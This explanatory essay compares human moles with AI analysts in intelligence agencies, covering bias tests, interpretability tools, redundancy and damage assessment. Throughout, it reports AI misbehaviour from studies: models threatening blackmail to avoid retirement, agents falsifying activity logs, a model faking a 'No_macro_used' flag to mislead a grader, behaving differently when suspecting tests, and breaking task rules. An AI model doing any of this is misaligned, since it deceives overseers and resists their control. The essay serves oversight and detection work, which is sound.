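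One remedy is for users to reach their own conclusion before they see the assistant's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people who have to do this rely less on an AI system's mistakes. An editor could read the five troop reports and write down her conclusion before opening the draft. This would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save, so an agency might reserve it for its most important judgements. Asking the assistant to explain itself is less promising because, according to the same research, explanations can make people rely on a system too much unless checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task themselves.

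A busy editor might instead ask an AI model whether the draft is fair. If she asks the model that wrote it, the usefulness of the check depends on what caused the slant. If training led the model to give the bridging report too little weight, it will probably do the same when it reviews the draft.

If the slant came from an instruction to the drafting assistant, the same model could help expose it. In the *JANUS* experiment, each model wrote a more balanced summary under neutral instructions. An editor could request a new summary under neutral instructions and compare it with the draft, but she would need to know that nobody had tampered with her copy's instructions. Another developer's model would help expose some slants that come from training, but not those that both models share.

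An agency could measure how much its reviewers catch by giving teams of analysts and editors a set of old reports and an assistant that secretly favours one conclusion. Some editors would check the analysts' drafts with the same assistant, and others would read the reports themselves. The agency could then count how many final judgements still left out the evidence the assistant had hidden.

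## Where the comparison between spies and AI analysts holds and fails

Specialists in human insiders have begun to write about AI models too. They agree that a model with access to secrets is an insider, but differ over how much it otherwise resembles a mole.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, make a cautious case for the comparison. Paul Martin once ran the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could harm it, and they say the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". But they doubt that models intend to deceive anyone. In their view, a model produces plausible text whether or not it is true.

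They still think an AI insider might be harder to detect than a human one, partly because its training text probably includes every published insider case. Their shorter RUSI article, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, says without qualification that AI insiders "will be harder to find". Neither version offers a measurement, so the cautious wording is better. They also thought a model was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner planned to retire it. A few months later, in Anthropic's tests set in invented companies, models threatened blackmail to avoid being retired. The models may have been imitating fiction, but the same behaviour could still harm an agency.

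Pistillo and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable". They point out that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, while most American rules on insider threats refer to "a person" and so may not cover them. Agencies already have programmes for watching their staff, so models could for now be the greater risk. This is a good argument for changing the rules. The claim that the risks are indistinguishable is true of some consequences, since the colonel in the foreign defence ministry is in the same danger whether a person or a model reveals his name. It is much less true of detection, because an investigator would need different evidence in each case.

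Graves defines the counterintelligence problem more narrowly. She treats a wrong answer as an accuracy problem and a software vulnerability as a cybersecurity problem. In her view, counterintelligence becomes relevant when a system has trusted access, some discretion, and influence over what the agency believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. She would assign this work to an officer inside the agency, who would check which models had used which data and whether they behaved differently on important work. The officer would also periodically vet each model again, as agencies do with staff.

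Her distinction is easier to state than it would be to apply. An officer who finds that a summary left out the report on bridging equipment cannot tell at first whether he has an accuracy problem or something worse. Graves accepts that most of the oddities he investigates will turn out to be innocent.

### Error, overeagerness and betrayal

The main objection to the comparison is that AI failures seldom look like betrayal. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe a monitoring system at Google that has reviewed a million tasks carried out by coding agents. Most of the events it flagged did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the task or was too eager to complete it. They do not say how large the majority was. Their count may also miss agents that hid their intentions well, just as lists of known spies omit those who were never caught.

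Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question by measuring how consistently models go wrong. They divided a model's error into bias, which is a steady pull towards one wrong answer, and variance, which is random scatter:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right estimate of the probability of an attack is 20 percent, and an assistant answers the same question thirty times. Its answers average 35 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The squared bias is 15² = 225 and the variance is 10² = 100, so about 31 percent of its mean squared error is random. A mole who wanted to exaggerate the threat would have a large squared bias, while a confused assistant would have a large variance.

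Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini on science questions, coding and safety problems. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

This is useful evidence against assuming that every faulty model is patiently scheming, but the random share of a model's errors doesn't measure how large its consistent bias is. A model's errors can be mostly random and still include enough bias to matter. The method also needs a known right answer, which an analyst estimating a foreign leader's intentions does not have. The models also date from 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later continued for three days, which is hard to describe as random, though "overeager"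 describes them fairly well.

There is also some evidence of concealment outside the laboratory. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that they considered related to scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. But their criteria also allowed incidents in which the model disobeyed openly, or hid something without pursuing a misaligned goal. People are also more likely to post about unusual behaviour than ordinary behaviour, so the figures cannot show how common such incidents are.

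*AI Safety* (2026), a paper that sorts the year's incidents by type of failure, has examples of both kinds. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent treated an unrelated software project as one it had permission to work on. OpenAI's agents found ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, which the paper lists as deception. Whatever its cause, this behaviour would have misled anyone who relied on the record.

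The objection is probably right about how often each kind of failure occurs. Counterintelligence is still relevant, since agencies keep mole hunters even though nearly all their staff are loyal. But how often each failure occurs should affect how the mole hunters work. An officer who assumes from the start that every odd summary serves a hidden purpose will repeat Angleton's mistake, and will have far more oddities to misinterpret than Angleton did.

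### Likenesses that matter in practice

Organisations buy AI models because the models can read far more than people can, and Martin and Mercer observe that the job therefore requires wide access. This conflicts with compartmentation. An assistant that picks the forty most important reports out of a thousand has to read all thousand, including many that no single analyst would be cleared to see.

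Like moles, models can also respond to how they are checked. Hanssen read the FBI's files on its search for a spy, while a model may only need to notice that a prompt sounds like a test. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence that suspicion affects behavior than the earlier finding that models blackmailed less in runs where they wrote that the situation was a test, because the researchers changed the suspicion themselves.

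Dependence on the reports is a similarity between the agencies' situations more than between spies and AI analysts. The CIA kept issuing reports from sources it doubted, partly because the Pentagon kept asking for them. Analysts who rely on an AI assistant for a morning summary would have a similar reason to play down doubts about it. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

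Satisfied readers are poor evidence that a model is sound. CNAS describes a robot arm that researchers trained with human ratings to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded. CNAS suggests that a model trained to write analysis might similarly learn to look rigorous without being rigorous. Such a model might win praise from its managers, as Montes did, but she had to master her subject to earn it and the model might not.

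An agency also has similar work to do after discovering a spy or an untrustworthy AI analyst. If a model has slanted six months of drafts, its developer can repair the model, but only the agency can find the judgements that relied on those drafts.

### No handler and no bank account

Evidence from the foreign services they spied for exposed most of the long-serving moles. If a state planted a slant in an AI analyst, somebody in that state knows about it, and a defector or an intercepted message could reveal it. If the slant arose by accident in training, no foreign service has a file on it. The closest thing to an enemy archive is then the training data, which the developer holds but which may contain no document that explains the fault.

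A model also has no life outside its work for investigators to examine. Ames's house and his lunches with a diplomat were evidence that did not depend on his work. Martin and Mercer reviewed the checks employers make before trusting somebody, such as criminal records, debts and suspicious travel, and found none that applied directly to a model. The closest substitutes are tests of its abilities and honesty.

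Most known human insiders turned after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, and planned infiltration is less common. But a model that acquired a hidden objective in training already has it when the agency receives the model, so the checks made before granting access matter more for models than for people. Later checks matter too, because staff may gradually rewrite a model's instructions, and a vendor can change part of a commercial system without its customers noticing.

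An agency can switch off an AI assistant on much weaker evidence than it should need to act against a person, provided its analysts can still do their jobs that day without it. The FBI harmed an innocent man when it mistook Brian Kelley for a spy.

### Running the same analyst twice

An agency can have a model redo an assessment as many times as it likes with one fact changed. Nobody could have asked Montes to do this with the 1998 assessment of Cuba. The agency could give an assistant the five reports on the troops near the border thirty times, then do the same with the names of the two countries swapped. If the assistant predicts an attack much more often from one country than from the other on otherwise identical evidence, it is biased.

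Repetition matters because a difference found in a single comparison might be due to chance. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several of a model's answers made its errors less random. In the attack estimate example, averaging all thirty answers would remove nearly all of the random error but leave the 15-point lean, which would then be much easier to see. Human slant is harder to isolate because someone reviewing Montes's reports would have to compare them with those of colleagues whose views she had helped to shape.

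The test can still fail. History might justify an assistant's preference for one country, and the agency would have to judge that for itself. Old cases are also risky, because the model's training data may include how the crisis ended, and an exercise about last year's troops may look like a test. Recent, unpublished reports mixed in with ordinary work would be better.

### Turning a model's activity into English

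An investigator may also be able to look inside the model. While a model processes text, it represents what it is working on as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate those numbers into English. They work at Anthropic, and their method uses three copies of a model:

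1. The first copy stays as it is and supplies the activations.
2. The second turns an activation into a short English explanation.
3. The third reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the original numbers.

Training rewards the second copy when the third rebuilds the activation closely. If the English is enough to rebuild most of the activation, it should carry much of the same information. The researchers score the reconstruction from 0, for one no better than guessing the average activation, to 1, for a perfect match. Their translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

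During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. It did not explain the line in anything it wrote, but the translated activations described the line as a trick to mislead the grader.

The translations also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known coding test and in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Because nobody can directly observe what a model suspects, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these signs indirectly. They made test prompts more realistic, which tended to make the signs rarer, and strengthened the model's internal representation of being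 tested, which made them more common. They caution against taking the percentages literally, because they counted a transcript if any one of fifty sampled points showed suspicion.

In a harder trial, AI investigators examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Earlier investigators had needed the model's training data to succeed reliably. Without that data, the new investigators found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the translator, compared with under 3 percent with other tools. Even this low rate matters when there are no incriminating documents to find. But the researchers had help that a real investigator would lack, because earlier work had shown them where in the model to look. A translator trained on a later stage of the model's processing did not reveal the objective.

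The explanations can be wrong. In one case the translator quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain those words. An investigator can catch that error by reading the text, but cannot check an invented motive the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes that recur at several points more than single details, and they look for other evidence before they accept a finding.

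Later papers disagree about how much the explanations reveal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares one list of numbers with another and does not test whether any sentence in the explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the translator's own processing rather than that of the model under inspection. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), however, reports a test in which researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess facts such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's first language. The model was almost always more accurate when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the original text, so the translations held information that it did not give when asked directly.

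Researchers can look up a writer's first language but not a motive, so for now an agency should treat a translated motive as a lead. The FBI had what looked like physical evidence against Kelley, but it was a map of his jogging route.

The method is also hard to use at scale, because the translator writes hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, for each activation. If last night's thousand reports came to 600,000 tokens and each token needed a 300-token explanation, the full translation would run to 180 million tokens. An investigator would have to choose a few points to read.

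### Whether a customer can look inside

Training such a translator requires the model's weights. An agency that rents a commercial model normally sends it text and gets text back. Anthropic released trained translators for several open models, whose weights anyone can download, but not for Claude. So an agency that wants to do its own inspection could choose an open model or negotiate access to a closed one. Running a vendor's model on a secret government network does not by itself give the government the right to inspect the model's internals. The CIA's inspection rights over its AI coworkers do not appear to be publicly known.

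The agency might also have its own version of a model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a developer has reportedly used Pentagon data for fine-tuning, which means further training on a customer's material. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training a new translator for every such copy would cost more than the audit. Its researchers instead reused existing translators on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three of these models read identical text, the translator gave a different answer for each, so it could not have got those answers from the text alone.

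*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a similar approach recovered the hidden word from most of the models tested. The approach was worse than the best existing methods at detecting a broader kind of misalignment that fine-tuning can cause. A subtle preference for one country's interests is probably more like that broader misalignment than like a secret word.

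If the agency can't inspect the model, it has to rely on the vendor's account, and CNAS notes that outsiders find it hard to judge whether a developer has done enough. The vendor, however, usually can't see the secret reports on which the model went wrong. Graves argues that the two therefore have to work together. For example, vendor engineers with security clearances might inspect the model inside the agency, while the agency's own officers choose which cases to examine.

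### Ten analysts and ten copies

An agency that replaces ten analysts with ten copies of one model changes how its risk is distributed. Suppose each human analyst has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The chance that all ten are compromised is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the model has the same 1 percent chance of a hidden fault, there is a 1 percent chance that all ten copies have the fault and a 99 percent chance that none of them do.

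| | Ten independent analysts | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised | 9.6% | 1% |
| More than half compromised | About 1 in 5 billion | 1% |
| All ten compromised | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |
| Average number compromised | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average is the same in both columns. An agency staffed by people is more likely to have a traitor than one staffed by copies of one AI, but the traitor will almost certainly have honest colleagues who might question his drafts. If one copy is unsound, they all are, so no sound copy is left to notice the problem.

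The calculation assumes that people turn traitor independently, which understates the chance of having several traitors at once. Philby recommended Maclean and Burgess, and Burgess brought in Blunt. The calculation also assumes that all copies of the model behave alike. A fault might appear only with certain subjects or instructions, so the copy that covers Cuba could do sound work while the one that covers Russia does not. Random mistakes also differ between copies, so comparing several answers still helps to catch them. The 1 percent figure for the model is invented, because nobody has measured the actual rate.

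Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of a fault and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are faulty is one in 10,000. But vendors collect much of the same text from the internet. Suppose a fifth of each model's risk comes from a cause they share, such as planted documents that both developers picked up. The chance that both are faulty then rises to about one in 500. That is still a fifth of the risk of relying on one model, but only if a sound model would notice what the faulty one had done.

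Using copies of one AI model does make an investigation easier. Arresting Ames did not lead the FBI to Hanssen, but an agency that finds a fault in one copy knows at once to suspect the others and can test them all together.

### Reopening work that a model shaped

The team that assessed the damage from Ames had to ask Pentagon offices which reports had influenced them, and relied on what people remembered. An agency could assess the damage from a model much better if it kept the right records from the start. Graves proposes that agencies track what their models can access and which products they influence, so that officials know what to reopen, but a damage assessment would need more detailed records than that.

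| Record | What investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the dates it was in use | Separate the affected work from the rest |
| Instructions given to the model, including later edits | Tell a fault in the model from a fault in its instructions |
| Every report the model received, and the order in which it ranked them | Find evidence that it left out or buried |
| The model's drafts and the changes people made | See which of its wording survived |
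| Finished products that used each draft, and later ones that cited them | Trace a slanted judgement forward |

Reviewing only the finished products would not be enough. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which web agents broke the rules they had been given in nearly 40 percent of the tasks they completed successfully, which someone looking only at the results would have missed. The records should also come from a system the model cannot write to, since OpenAI's agents managed to falsify an activity record.

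Suppose the agency finds that an assistant helped with 2,000 assessments over six months while it was biased towards predicting attacks. Investigators could give the original reports to the faulty version and to a corrected one, many times each, and compare the results. They need to rerun the faulty version because they might otherwise mistake chance differences for bias. Analysts who had not used the assistant could then start with the assessments where the two versions differed most, and read the reports that had been left out. They should also check a random sample of the other assessments, because the corrected version may share some of the bias, and the two versions would then agree and both be wrong.

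This is possible only if the old version still exists. A vendor that withdraws a model would have to keep a copy or leave one with the agency, and the contract would have to require this in advance.

Records this complete are dangerous because they would show which sources support which judgements across the whole agency. Hanssen did a good deal of harm with a much cruder case system. The agency could divide the records between departments and let investigators combine them only after someone finds a fault, though this would slow the assessment.

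Some of the damage would leave no record. In experiments, people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant shifted their own opinions towards its slant. An analyst who spent six months reading summaries that made an attack look likely may keep expecting one, and may let that expectation shape assessments written without the model.
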